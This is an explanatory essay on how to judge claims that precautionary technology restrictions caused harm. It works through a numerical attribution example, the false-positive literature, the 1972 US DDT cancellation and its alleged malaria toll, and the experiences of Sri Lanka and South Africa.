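# When precautionary technology restrictions are later blamed for harm, and what AI policy can learn

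## Precautionary restrictions and how to test a claim that one caused harm

A precautionary restriction is a legal limit that a government places on a technology before anyone has proven it harmful, to prevent serious or irreversible damage. Governments have restricted pesticides, drugs, crops and food additives in this way, and legislators are now writing such limits for artificial intelligence. Critics later blame some of these restrictions for deaths, illness or economic loss. In the best-known case, they blame the 1972 cancellation of the insecticide DDT in the United States for millions of malaria deaths.

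Claims that a restriction caused harm are hard to judge because they compare what happened with what would have happened without the restriction (the counterfactual), which nobody observed. Critics and defenders of the restriction can each imagine a counterfactual that suits their side. It helps to define the terms and settle the arithmetic before looking at any real case.

### The precautionary principle and its two forms

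The standard statement of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which 178 nations signed at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", it bars states from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This is the weak form of the principle, which requires very little beyond not treating uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. Percival (2006) points out in *Who's Afraid of the Precautionary Principle?* that Principle 15 does not settle how serious the threat must be or which measure a government should take.

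The strong form puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must show that a product is safe before selling it. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists endorsed this version at the Wingspread conference in 1998. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that, contrary to a common misreading, the developer must prove safety up to some threshold, not with absolute certainty. The rule's effect then depends almost entirely on where that threshold is set. US law already works this way for new drugs and pesticides, which no company may sell until a federal agency has approved them after specified tests. Sachs (2011), another legal scholar, defends the strong form against critics who call it a vague abstraction.

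The two forms tend to lead to different claims of harm. When a government restricts a product already on sale, people lose something they had, and the effects may show up in health statistics. The effects don't show up this way when a government keeps a product off the market until its maker proves it safe, because nobody can identify the patients an unsold drug would have cured.

Few restrictions are total or permanent. An exemption frees a use, user or situation from the rule or allows it on conditions, as when a park that bans vehicles lets ambulances in. A review clause requires someone to re-examine the rule at a set time or when a set event occurs. Under a sunset clause, the rule lapses on a set date unless someone renews it, whereas a rule with only a review clause stays in force even if everyone forgets about it.

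A false positive is a restriction on something that turns out not to be dangerous enough to justify it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a virus scanner that blocks a harmless program. A scanner that lets a malicious program through makes the opposite error, a false negative.

### Four questions for any charge of harm

1. What did the rule forbid, and what did it exempt? If the rule left the life-saving use free, the critic has to find some other route from the rule to the deaths, such as a supplier who stopped production or a donor who took fright.
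2. Did the rule cause the fall in use, or did price, resistance, funding or reputation? Resistance here means the inherited ability of a pest to survive a chemical, which can make a product useless with no help from any regulator.
3. What did the substitute do? A substitute is whatever people use in place of the restricted technology, with its own benefits and harms. Only the difference between the two can count against the rule.
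4. What harm did the rule prevent? Governments restrict products because they suspect them of something, and sometimes the suspicion is right.

In 2004 John Graham, who then ran the White House office that reviews regulations, argued that precaution after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident halted the construction of new reactors in the United States and left the country dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner reply in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that the decline started years earlier. By September 1974 utilities had delayed 57 of 191 planned or unfinished plants by a year or more. Fourteen months later they had deferred 122 and cancelled nine. From 1975 to 1978 they ordered only 11 new units. Inflation had raised the cost of borrowing, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than forecast. The accident may well have deepened the slump, but it cannot have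 caused the earlier delays and cancellations.

### A worked example

Suppose a regulator withdraws a product that would have prevented 10,000 deaths over the next ten years. Critics therefore accuse the regulator of killing 10,000 people.

People did not go without, however. They switched to a substitute, which averted 7,000 deaths over the same ten years, and the shortfall is therefore 3,000. Nor was the rule the only reason that people stopped using the product, since its price had risen and it was working less well. Suppose that the rule caused 40% of the fall in use. That makes 1,200 deaths attributable to it. The product was also somewhat toxic, and by reducing its use the rule prevented 500 other deaths. The net toll is 700:

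0.40 × (10,000 − 7,000) − 500 = 700

The charge of 10,000 deaths is about fourteen times too high, but it has some basis. A defender who only refuted that figure would leave 700 deaths unexplained.

The rule's 40% share has to apply to both the harms and the benefits. If the whole fall in use prevented 1,250 poisoning deaths, the rule prevented 500 of them. A defender who attributes only 40% of the shortfall to the rule but credits it with preventing all 1,250 deaths turns a net toll of 700 deaths into a net gain of 50 lives.

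When the 40% is applied to both the deaths the rule caused and the deaths it prevented, it affects only the size of the net toll. At 100%, that toll would rise to 1,750 deaths. A more effective substitute, however, could reverse the result. If it had averted 9,000 deaths instead of 7,000, the shortfall would be 1,000, the rule's share of it would be 400, and the rule would have saved 100 lives on balance.

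In real cases the 40% is usually the least certain number, so the result is often best given as a range. Causes overlap, and some of them are effects of the rule. If donors stop paying for a product because a rich country has restricted it, the loss of funding is part of the rule's effect and shouldn't be counted as a separate cause. And if rising prices would have ended the product's use within a year anyway, only the harm from losing that year of use can be attributed to the rule.

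### The general dispute

Many critics think this sort of reckoning will usually go against precaution. The legal scholar Frank Cross, in *Paradoxical Perils of the Precautionary Principle* (1996), called the principle "deeply perverse" in its effects on the environment and human welfare. A restriction can deprive people of benefits larger than the harm it prevents, or push them towards something worse. Cross also argued that the principle, applied to regulation itself, would forbid almost any new rule, because regulators could hardly ever prove for certain that the rule would have no bad effects on health. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein later made a similar objection that the strong form of the principle prohibits both acting and not acting, since both carry risks, and so leaves the government paralysed.

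Percival replies that these critics are attacking a version of the precautionary principle that no regulator has adopted, while Cross and others concede that the Rio wording is unobjectionable. He also sees no reason why substitutes should be systematically worse than the products they replace. He adds that critics who count the side effects of regulation tend to count only the bad ones. For instance, US limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust cleaned the air and also cut deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide.

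The straw-man reply defeats the paralysis argument, but it is much weaker against the claim that particular restrictions backfire, which Percival grants can happen. The US National Academies observe that relying on caution to protect people assumes regulators can remove a hazard without creating significant new risks. Whether they can is a factual question in each case, and the parties have reasons to slant their answers. After the US Environmental Protection Agency banned most asbestos products in 1989, a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban and faulted the agency for, among other things, not analysing the dangers of the substitutes. Percival considers the producers' sudden concern about substitutes disingenuous. He may be right, but he is not a neutral witness, because he represented an environmental group in those proceedings.

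Percival's best evidence is the history of leaded petrol. Workers making the lead additive died in the 1920s, and the fuel came off the market while scientists studied it. Sales resumed after a study that covered only short-term exposure and left out children, the group most at risk. An expert panel had recommended long-term research, but for more than four decades almost nobody outside the lead industry did any. Percival rightly treats this as a case of too little precaution. The decision to permit sales also needed a review clause and didn't have one.

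The largest collection of such stories is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, whose first volume, published in 2001, covers fourteen hazards. Reports of radiation injuries go back to 1896 and a credible warning about asbestos to 1898, ninety-one years before the American ban that failed in court. The agency attributes the delays to the fact that the costs of prevention are tangible, immediate and easy to assign, whereas the harms of doing nothing come later and fall on no one in particular. That explanation fits a filter on a factory chimney but fits a delayed medicine badly, because the patient who dies waiting is as hard to identify as the victim of asbestos.

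### How often is precaution mistaken?

The editors of the 2001 volume asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they found suitable. To fill that gap, the second volume, published in 2013, included a chapter by Hansen and Tickner. The chapter builds on an earlier paper. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) used a literature search and expert interviews to collect 88 cases that somebody had called false positives.

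To accept a case, they required that a regulator had acted on a suspected risk and that later evidence gave at least "high confidence", from 67% upwards, that the activity did not pose that risk. They relied first on international scientific reviews, then on national ones, then on journal articles. The 88 cases came out like this:

| Category | Meaning | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | Evidence of a hazard and of exposure to it | 28 | Acid rain |
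| The jury is still out | Uncertain or disputed evidence | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | A public scare, but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | The critic overlooked another danger | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Risk-risk trade-off | Action against one risk creates another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | Meets the definition | 4 | Saccharin |

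Two of the four false positives were not limits on a technology. In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. Officials suspended the programme after about 40 million people had been vaccinated and 107 cases of a rare nerve disease had been reported, six of them fatal. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture decided on extra corn planting because it expected a crop blight as devastating as the previous year's, but the blight was milder. The other two false positives concerned saccharin and food irradiation. Saccharin had to carry a warning label from 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but the mechanism appears irrelevant to humans. US regulators withdrew permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968 and did not allow irradiated spices until 1983. Hansen and Tickner think consumers lost little by the delay, because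 better hygiene could achieve the same result.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that "fear of false positives is misplaced", but the evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that their criteria can label unknown or even nonexistent risks "real", for example by treating a regulator's deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values, or a statistical association as a proven cause. Hansen and Tickner also admit that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently.

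The 32 undecided cases matter more than how the borderline ones were classified, because if half proved harmless, the count of false positives would rise from four to as many as twenty. Four in 88 is also not an error rate for regulation, since most of the cases came from a few books and articles by critics, who picked them to make a point. *Late lessons* chose its cases the same way, so neither collection can show how often precaution goes wrong.

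Hansen and Tickner tested whether the suspected danger was real. That does not settle whether a restriction caused harm, because a restriction on a real danger can still kill more people than it saves. Their definition of a false positive excludes such risk-risk trade-offs, which are what Cross was worried about. In a separate study, *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2008) found that few alleged trade-offs were genuine and that safer alternatives had often been available at the time.

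Nitrites are an example of how a regulator can handle a real trade-off. They prevent botulism in cured meat, but they can also form compounds that cause cancer. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture chose to lower the permitted amount rather than ban them, and it required producers to add vitamin C or a close chemical relative, which blocks the reaction that forms the compounds. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon had no confirmable traces of the compounds.

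"DDT and malaria" is also among the 88 cases, listed under "real risk". That classification addresses whether DDT is hazardous, but it doesn't measure how many people caught malaria because of the restriction.

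## The 1972 US cancellation of DDT and the claim that it caused malaria deaths

DDT is a cheap, long-lasting insecticide. A chemist made it in 1874, but nobody knew that it killed insects until 1939. The Allies used it against typhus and malaria in the Second World War, and American farmers adopted it widely after 1945. About 1.35 billion pounds of it were used in the United States over three decades. Its persistence meant that one spraying worked for months, but also that it lingered in soil and water, collected in the fat of animals and passed up the food chain. Rachel Carson, an American science writer, brought these dangers to wide public attention in *Silent Spring* in 1962.

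### How the United States withdrew DDT

American companies could sell a pesticide only for uses that the federal government had registered, so officials could withdraw DDT one use at a time. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *DDT Regulatory History* (1975), the Department of Agriculture first cancelled uses between November 1967 and April 1969, including those against house flies and cockroaches, in milk rooms, and on the leaves of more than 17 crops. In November 1969 the department moved to cancel uses on tobacco, on shade trees and in home gardens, and in August 1970 it cancelled uses on 50 food crops, on livestock and in buildings.

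The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a campaign group, thought this was too slow and went to court. EPA took over pesticide regulation in December 1970. A month later, under a court order that EDF had won, EPA gave notice that it would cancel every remaining use of DDT. EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, refused to suspend sales during the case because he saw no evidence of an imminent hazard, and companies kept selling it.

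Thirty-one companies that made DDT products asked for a hearing. The hearing lasted from August 1971 to March 1972, with 125 expert witnesses and 9,312 pages of transcript. The hearing examiner, Edmund Sweeney, then recommended withdrawing almost all the cancellation notices. He accepted that DDT could harm wildlife but judged that its value to farmers outweighed the harm. He found no evidence that DDT caused mutations or birth defects in people, and he considered the evidence on cancer inconclusive.

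Ruckelshaus reviewed the case himself and decided the other way, cancelling nearly all the remaining crop uses on 14 June 1972. Steve Milloy, a prominent critic of environmental regulation, has since accused him of ignoring his own examiner, Sweeney. Easter's *Ruckelshaus, Sweeney and DDT* (2020), a blog post first published in 2007, compares what the two men wrote and finds that Ruckelshaus quoted Sweeney at length and explained where he disagreed. Easter is openly partisan, but the comparison is easy to check. The main disagreement was over cotton. Both men wanted to keep DDT available for disease control, so even if Ruckelshaus was wrong to reject Sweeney's advice, following it would have made no difference to malaria.

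Ruckelshaus delayed the order's effective date to 31 December 1972 to give EPA and the Department of Agriculture six months to train farmers to handle methyl parathion, the main substitute for DDT on cotton. Methyl parathion breaks down much faster than DDT but is far more poisonous to the person spraying it, and four people had died when tobacco growers first adopted it.

Both sides appealed. The manufacturers wanted the court to annul the order, while EDF wanted it extended to the uses that Ruckelshaus had spared, including public health. The D.C. Circuit rejected both appeals on 13 December 1973 in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency*. The judges asked only whether substantial evidence supported the decision, and they conceded that the same evidence "possibly might support contrary conclusions as well". They gave Sweeney's report limited weight, partly because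 he was a specialist in coal mine accidents. They also held that Ruckelshaus could act on potentially great dangers without proof beyond reasonable doubt, which makes the order a precautionary restriction in the sense used here.

### What the order left free

Ruckelshaus exempted public health, quarantine (treatment to stop pests from spreading to new areas) and exports from the cancellation. He thought it unwise to leave health officials with only one or two chemicals, and compared them to doctors, who need more than one medicine to choose from. He also repeated an earlier statement that EPA "will not presume to regulate the felt necessities of other countries".

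He also gave the growers of three minor crops (green peppers on the Delmarva peninsula, onions, and stored sweet potatoes) a chance to show that they could not manage without DDT. By April 1973, EPA had cancelled the last farm registrations and refused a new one for sweet potatoes, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Cancellation of Last Agricultural Registrations for DDT Use* (1973).

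The health exemption required a label that restricted DDT to public health officials, the military and a few others, and warned that it harmed the environment. EPA's *DDT* (1975), a review that Congress had demanded, concluded that the order had "virtually no effect" on public health uses but may have made DDT somewhat harder for health agencies to obtain. American agencies rarely needed it by then, since they had other insecticides against most disease carriers.

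### Emergency exemptions, 1973 to 1975

In October 1972 Congress amended the pesticide law so that EPA could let federal and state agencies use a cancelled pesticide in an emergency. EPA also kept the power to register a use temporarily. Within a few years, it received three requests for DDT.

Northern Idaho and eastern Washington grew 95% of the country's dried peas, and since 1970 a beetle called the pea leaf weevil had been attacking the crop. Only DDT controlled it. Without DDT, growers expected to lose 600 to 800 pounds an acre out of a normal yield of 1,200 to 1,600. They could have switched to barley, but it was worth $101 an acre, compared with $380 for peas. EPA granted DDT a temporary registration from April to 1 August 1973, and another for 90 days in 1974.

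The conditions limited the spraying. Scouts counted weevils field by field, and pilots could spray only where the count passed a threshold. About 12% of some 89,000 acres qualified. The growers' commission, the Department of Agriculture and EPA shared the cost of testing other insecticides. By the 1975 season, two of these were registered and DDT was no longer needed.

The second request came from the Forest Service, which wanted to use DDT against the Douglas-fir tussock moth, whose caterpillars strip trees of their needles. EPA had refused earlier requests because it thought the benefits did not justify the risks. After an investigation, a technical seminar and public hearings, it agreed in February 1974 that an economic emergency was possible and that no effective alternative existed. The Forest Service, the states of Oregon and Washington and private landowners sprayed about 430,000 acres.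 The spraying killed almost all the aquatic insects in one stream, and they had not noticeably recovered a month later. The number of trees saved is uncertain, because outbreaks of forest pests often collapse within three to five years without treatment.

EPA refused the third request, from Louisiana, in March 1975 and again in April. The state wanted to treat 450,000 acres of cotton against the tobacco budworm, which would have taken 2.25 million pounds of DDT, about seven times as much as the tussock moth campaign used and nearly a fifth of the country's annual use just before the order. EPA said Louisiana had no substantial new evidence about the cancer risk, the environmental damage or the need for DDT on cotton.

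The difference in treatment is easy to defend. The 1972 hearing had not considered the pea leaf weevil, and it had not dealt with forests because federal agencies had already stopped using DDT there as a matter of policy. The hearing had examined cotton more thoroughly than any other use. Louisiana was asking EPA to reverse its central decision, and granting an exemption for each cotton pest would soon have left the order with no practical effect.

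### The charge

In 1971, the year before the cancellation, Thomas Jukes, a biochemist who had worked for the chemical company American Cyanamid, argued that banning DDT would create a worldwide prejudice against it, that the antimalarial campaign would collapse, and that people would die. The Environment & Society Portal's *Industrial and Agricultural Interests Fight Back* follows the argument from Jukes to Michael Crichton's 2004 novel *State of Fear*, in which a character says that banning DDT killed more people than Hitler. American free-market think tanks helped the argument spread widely online in 2007, the centenary of Carson's birth. Milloy put up an online "malaria clock" in which he blamed the ban for every malaria death since 1972.

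Some people who make this charge do not oppose regulation. In *How Rachel Carson Cost Millions of People Their Lives* (The Daily Beast, 2017), Offit, a paediatrician best known for defending childhood vaccines, calls the ban on farm use reasonable and admires most of Carson's work. But he claims that tens of millions of people, most of them children under five, have died unnecessarily since programmes gave up DDT in the mid-1970s.

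Jukes's version is the most defensible because it doesn't depend on any legal ban outside the United States. American factories made large quantities of DDT that the US aid agency and the United Nations bought for malaria control. If the US government considered DDT too dangerous for cotton fields, foreign donors and health ministries might well hesitate to pay for spraying it inside homes, and malaria programmes could lose their insecticide even where it was still legal.

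### What the order did to the use of DDT

The claim that the order itself took DDT away from malaria programmes fails the first of the four tests for a charge of harm, which concerns what the rule forbade. Ruckelshaus exempted health uses and exports. Michael Hiltzik made this point against Offit in the Los Angeles Times in 2017, and added that EPA banned DDT after months of hearings, not "immediately", as Offit wrote. American health officials used the exemption against plague-carrying fleas in Colorado, New Mexico and Nevada.

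Most of the fall in American DDT use came before the 1972 order. Use dropped roughly 85%, from a peak of about 80 million pounds in 1959 to just under 12 million by the early 1970s. EPA attributed this decline to resistant insects, better insecticides, public concern and earlier government restrictions. Those restrictions were also precautionary, but they cannot have started the decline, which began years before the first cancellations in 1967. Cotton accounted for over 80% of the DDT still used in the early 1970s.

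The fall in exports, from about 70 million pounds in 1970 to 35 million in 1972, is harder to interpret. The order had not yet taken effect and never applied to exports, so its restrictions did not cause it. Publicity around the hearing might have frightened buyers, as Jukes predicted. But the World Health Organization's member states had concluded in 1969 that they could not eradicate malaria worldwide, which would have reduced demand anyway. EPA's figures don't show how much each contributed.

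In the United States, substitutes for DDT mattered mainly on farms, since the country had eliminated malaria by 1960. The switch cost cotton growers about $7.75 million and consumers 2.2 cents a head per year. Pepper growers on the Delmarva peninsula paid about $25 an acre instead of $6.50 to control one pest, and in the first year they also lost some of their crop to armyworms, which DDT had apparently been controlling. The risk of poisoning from methyl parathion, a substitute, was more serious. If the order killed anyone in the United States, the victims were most likely farm workers, who are rarely mentioned in the public argument about DDT.

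The harm DDT did to wildlife weighs in favor of the cancellation. In the 1975 review, EPA's staff examined nearly 500 articles published since the hearing and found nothing to overturn Ruckelshaus's conclusions about fish and birds. EPA was judging its own decision, but the evidence on birds of prey was strong and has held up. DDE, which forms when DDT breaks down, thins eggshells. As DDE declined off Long Island, the number of young ospreys leaving the nest each year rose from 4 to 26, and bald eagles have since recovered across the country.

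The evidence that DDT endangered people was weaker. Ruckelshaus relied on tumours in laboratory animals and acknowledged that no adequate human data existed. Offit writes that later studies in Europe and North America did not find the diseases Carson had described. Hiltzik cites a 2009 study that reported a growing body of evidence linking DDT to breast cancer, diabetes and impaired development in children, though the study described these links only as possible associations.

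Some defenders of the order have made an equally inflated claim in its favour. Easter suggests that Ruckelshaus "may well have saved millions of lives" by ending heavy farm spraying, which breeds resistant mosquitoes. But spraying cotton in Mississippi did not breed resistant mosquitoes in India, so the claim holds only if other countries restricted farm use because the United States had done so. Jukes's argument depends on the same kind of American influence, so anyone who credits the order with saving lives in this way must also accept that it could have led to deaths in the same way.

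### Sri Lanka

Sri Lanka, called Ceylon until 1972, is the example critics use most. Offit correctly reports that the country brought malaria down to 17 cases and then suffered an epidemic of 1.5 million, but he is wrong that it was "no longer able to use DDT". The epidemic came several years before the American order, when Sri Lanka was free to use DDT and was using it.

Sri Lanka began indoor residual spraying with DDT in 1945, coating the inside walls of houses so that mosquitoes resting there after biting would pick up a lethal dose. *Malaria Control and Elimination in Sri Lanka* (Abeyasinghe, Galappaththy and colleagues, 2012) reports that cases fell from 91,990 in 1953 to 17 in 1963. By then the country had joined the World Health Organization's global eradication programme, and it stopped spraying because the programme's plan required it.

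According to *On the road to eliminate malaria in Sri Lanka* (Karunaweera, Galappaththy and Wirth, 2014), the planners reasoned that if spraying completely interrupted transmission for a few years, the parasite would die out locally and a country could stop spraying without risk of malaria returning. They also had reason to hurry because mosquitoes in Greece had become resistant to DDT, which suggested that it would work only for a limited time. Their plan therefore called for about four years of spraying, followed by a phase in which health workers looked for remaining cases and treated them before they could spread.

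Sri Lanka seemed ready for that second phase. A 1960 survey of a fifth of the island's infants found no malaria, and only six of the 17 cases in 1963 were indigenous. In April 1963 the authorities stopped spraying except around jungle areas. This was seven months after *Silent Spring* appeared, but the rule for when to stop spraying predated the book.

New cases appeared within months, and the authorities resumed spraying in the affected areas, but it wasn't enough. According to Abeyasinghe and colleagues, the programme had cut back spraying, relaxed its surveillance and lost funding, and low rainfall made the outbreak worse. The island's main malaria mosquito breeds in still river pools, which rain in the wet zone normally flushes away. An estimated 1.5 million people fell ill in 1967 and 1968. The programme expanded spraying again the following year, but it never got back to the low case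 numbers of 1963, and major epidemics returned in the 1980s and early 1990s.

DDT resistance better explains Sri Lanka's failure to recover from the epidemic than the epidemic itself. Karunaweera and colleagues report that resistant mosquitoes were first found there in 1969, after the worst years. Some mosquitoes may have been resistant earlier without anyone noticing. Sri Lanka switched to another insecticide, malathion, in 1977 because DDT was failing as resistance spread. It had continued to use DDT for more than four years after the American order took effect. Karunaweera and colleagues caution that few documents survive from the period and that the exact reason for the programme's failure is unclear. They list people carrying the parasite without symptoms, migration and changes in mosquito behaviour as other possible causes.

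Writers on both sides quote different malaria case counts. One set comes from economist John Quiggin and blogger Tim Lambert, who defended Carson in the British magazine Prospect in 2008.

| Period | Cases | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 17 | Recorded cases, six of them indigenous | Karunaweera and colleagues |
| 1964 | 29 | Lowest point of the campaign, by this account | Prospect |
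| 1967–68 | 1.5 million | Estimate for two years | Abeyasinghe and colleagues |
| 1968–69 | 500,000 | Round total | Prospect |
| By 1969 | Over 500,000 | Reported cases | Karunaweera and colleagues |

The low figures differ because they describe different years. The high figures differ partly for the same reason, but apparently mostly because sources counted cases differently. The official series includes only infections that a laboratory confirmed by microscope from a blood sample. Many patients in a large epidemic never give a sample, so an estimate of everyone who fell ill can easily be three times the reported number. By any of these figures the epidemic was enormous, and it had peaked before Ruckelshaus signed the DDT cancellation.

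Offit's account of India has a similar problem. He writes that malaria there rose to 6 million cases by the late 1970s because the country could no longer use DDT. But Roger Bate, one of the best-known campaigners for DDT, wrote in 2008 that government-backed Indian companies were still making DDT for the country's own health programme.

Sri Lanka's experience does support one criticism of a different policy, that of stopping a protective measure early because of a few good years. Doing so can harm the health of a great many people. The 1963 decision to stop relied on surveillance to catch the first new cases and on money to respond to them, and both were cut back once malaria had almost disappeared.

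### Who promoted the charge

In their Prospect article, Quiggin and Lambert blame the tobacco industry for much of the story's success. In the early 1990s cigarette companies faced bans on smoking in public places, and they tried to discredit the science behind the bans by attacking "junk science" in general. A public relations firm set up the Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, which Philip Morris secretly funded and Milloy headed. Milloy and the entomologist J. Gordon Edwards took up the subject of DDT. Quiggin and Lambert describe the European Science and Environment Forum, which Bate led, as the tobacco companies' European version of the coalition. They call Bate a tobacco lobbyist and say he founded the pressure group Africa Fighting Malaria to set public health against environmentalism.

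Bate's *DDT works* (2008), also in Prospect, denies most of this. Bate says that the forum began in 1994 as a group debating climate change and that two charitable foundations provided most of its money. He admits that he consulted for Philip Morris for about a month in 1998 and later asked the company to fund a campaign for DDT, but says it never answered. He adds that tobacco companies had opposed DDT spraying because they feared it would contaminate their crop, and that his group had criticised British American Tobacco for opposing it in Uganda.

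Documents from the industry's archives settle part of the dispute. *Big Tobacco and the war on science* (Salon, 2008) quotes an internal Philip Morris email from October 1998 whose writer recalled paying Bate "up to GBP 10,000 per month". This monthly rate doesn't strictly contradict Bate's account of a single month, but the wording suggests a longer period. The article also cites a memo that apparently kept British American Tobacco informed about the forum's work. It calls the claim that tobacco companies created the forum the weakest link in Quiggin and Lambert's case, because Lambert had not answered Bate's denial.

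Bate also found a clear error in their article. They had written that nobody had ever used the American health exemption, but officials had used it in the plague-flea cases. Quiggin (2008), in *In praise of Rachel Carson*, accepted the correction and noted that it helped his side, because an exemption that officials actually use is hard to describe as a ban in disguise. He also conceded that the article could have said more about how far Bate had moved from his earlier position.

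Tobacco money may explain why the claim spread so widely after 1990, but it cannot explain the claim's origin, because Jukes had published it about twenty years earlier. Jukes had a connection to the chemical industry, while Offit seems to have had no connection to either the tobacco or the chemical industry. The argument should be judged on dates, quantities and causes, regardless of who paid to repeat it.

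On those terms, the case against Carson herself is weak. She wrote that it was "not my contention that chemical insecticides must never be used", and she warned that overuse would breed resistance. Offit replies that an author who tells readers DDT causes leukaemia cannot expect anything less than a total ban. His criticism has some merit when it comes to her medical claims, some of which had little evidence behind them. But the government stopped well short of a total ban when it acted, a decade after her book. Bate wrote in *Rachel Carson's Mixed Legacy* (2007) that she "should share some of the blame", but a year later he said that she was not to blame for what campaigners did after her death in 1964.

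The case against some environmental groups is stronger. EDF, whose campaign had helped bring about the cancellation, went to court to remove the public health exemption and lost. Quiggin and Lambert themselves quote a World Health Organization official who said that donors sometimes insisted on another insecticide even where DDT was the best choice. Bate accuses the World Bank and the US government of discouraging its use. He admits that nobody can know how many people died for lack of DDT, but insists without giving a calculation that "it must be millions". Any such deaths would have to result from what donors and health ministries did in particular countries, and Sri Lanka in the 1960s is not an example.

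## South Africa's return to DDT and the treaty exemption for malaria control

South Africa in the late 1990s fits the critics' account much better, and their charge of harm is partly true there. At the end of 1995 the province of KwaZulu-Natal, which borders Mozambique, stopped spraying houses with DDT, although no law required it to. In 2000 it recorded about 42,000 cases of malaria, and the epidemic subsided only after the province went back to DDT.

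### Why KwaZulu-Natal gave up DDT

South Africa began using DDT against malaria in 1946. House spraying wiped out the local population of *Anopheles funestus*, which mostly rests indoors. The government stopped using DDT against mosquito larvae in the early 1960s and banned it on farms in 1976, but still allowed house spraying. For about twenty years the country had a restriction with a health exemption, much like the American one of 1972, and malaria stayed low.

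Then health officials stopped using the exemption. Environmentalists wanted DDT gone, and many residents disliked the residue on their walls. Officials also had a good substitute in deltamethrin, one of the synthetic insecticides called pyrethroids. It was as cost-effective as DDT, one spraying lasted the whole malaria season, and people thought it less harmful to the environment. The health department's account of these reasons dates from 2000, when the policy had already failed, and it is unclear which reason was decisive. Officials might have resisted environmental pressure if deltamethrin had cost more, or they might have switched without that pressure because they had a substitute and residents were complaining.

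The first sign of trouble was that people were catching malaria in winter, when it is usually uncommon. Between 1996 and 1999, average monthly cases rose from 600 to more than 2,000. Survey teams then found the mosquito *A. funestus* in houses with pyrethroid on the walls. It breeds all year, which explained the winter cases. Pyrethroids no longer killed it, but DDT did. Munhenga, Oliver and colleagues (2022), in *Malaria risk and receptivity*, blame pyrethroid resistance for a substantial failure of malaria control in South Africa between 1996 and 2000.

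In March 2000 the province began spraying DDT again in traditional houses of mud, reed or wood. It kept pyrethroids for houses with plastered or painted walls.

### What ended the epidemic

Rajendra Maharaj, a senior malaria official in the national health department in 2000, later studied the results with two colleagues, one of them from the provincial malaria programme, so the study was not independent of the government that carried out the policy. They counted the cases that clinics had confirmed by rapid test or microscope, mapped which insecticide each homestead had received, and trapped mosquitoes to find where *A. funestus* was living. They then compared the years before and after March 2000. They had no untreated area as a control, because nobody would withhold spraying during an epidemic.

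Cases fell 95%, from about 42,000 in 2000 to fewer than 2,100 in 2002. After DDT returned, the trapping teams found no *A. funestus* in the north of the province.

DDT cannot account for the whole drop, because several other things changed over those two years. The epidemic had peaked during serious floods, so cases would probably have fallen in a drier year regardless of which insecticide was used. In February 2001 the province introduced artemisinin-based combination therapy, a much more effective drug treatment. South Africa was also working with its neighbours to control malaria across the border.

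Maharaj and his colleagues rely mainly on timing. Cases dropped soon after the spraying of March and May 2000, when DDT was the only one of these measures that had changed, but the malaria season ends in those months anyway. December 2000 is better evidence. Cases fell that month, although they normally rise then and there had been heavy rain in November. The new drugs arrived two months later.

Differences between areas also offer some evidence that DDT reduced malaria cases. In Mamfene, one of six areas where the teams had found mosquitoes of the *A. funestus* group, only 42% of buildings were of the traditional kind that received DDT, compared with 51% to 58% in the other five. Mamfene was also the only one of the six where cases did not fall below 500 in 2001. It had the most buildings, but only about a fifth more than the next largest area, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.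 However, six areas are very few, and the gap in coverage is small.

DDT most likely turned the epidemic around in 2000, with the drugs and the cross-border work accounting for much of the remaining decline in cases. Munhenga and colleagues also give DDT a crucial role.

If cases had stayed at the 1996 rate of 600 a month, the province would have had 7,200 in 2000 instead of 42,000. The difference of roughly 35,000 is close to an upper limit on the cases the switch caused that year, because the floods also contributed. Environmental pressure explains only part of the decision to switch, so the harm attributable to it is smaller still. That harm was serious, probably thousands of cases of a dangerous disease, but far less than the millions of deaths in the popular version.

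The Cato Institute, an American free-market think tank, used South Africa to argue that the effects can be "disastrous" when countries "bow to international pressure" and stop using DDT. It put the economic cost at between $15 million and $41 million for 2000 to 2002. That appears to be the total cost of malaria, not the extra cost of dropping DDT, and most of the period falls after South Africa had resumed using it. The warning about pressure is fair, but Cato's account would be more convincing if it gave equal weight to mosquitoes' resistance to pyrethroids, since officials who had switched to those insecticides only to save money would have faced the same epidemic.

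### Donors who would not pay

KwaZulu-Natal could return to DDT within about a year of discovering the resistance because DDT was still legal, factories in Asia still made it, and South Africa paid for its own malaria programme. Most African countries depended on foreign donors, so a legal exemption helped them little unless a donor would pay for the insecticide.

The Global Fund, which finances programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, gave no country money for DDT spraying in its first two funding rounds, although it gave several countries money for insecticide-treated bed nets. The Christian Science Monitor's *Push to fund DDT in fight against malaria in Africa* reported this in 2003, when 22 countries were still using DDT. The absence of grants doesn't show how many applications the fund turned down, because some health ministries may not have wanted DDT and others may have seen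 no point in applying.

Other evidence also suggests that donors were reluctant to fund DDT. By 2004 Eritrea was the only country spraying DDT with donor money. The World Bank provided the money on the understanding that Eritrea would look for alternatives. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) had not paid for any DDT, and the World Health Organization's malaria programme was discouraging countries from using it even though the organisation still approved it. In Mozambique, donors supplied 80% of the health budget and reportedly refused to allow DDT, but the country's head of infectious disease control thought environmental concerns were the smaller part of the explanation.

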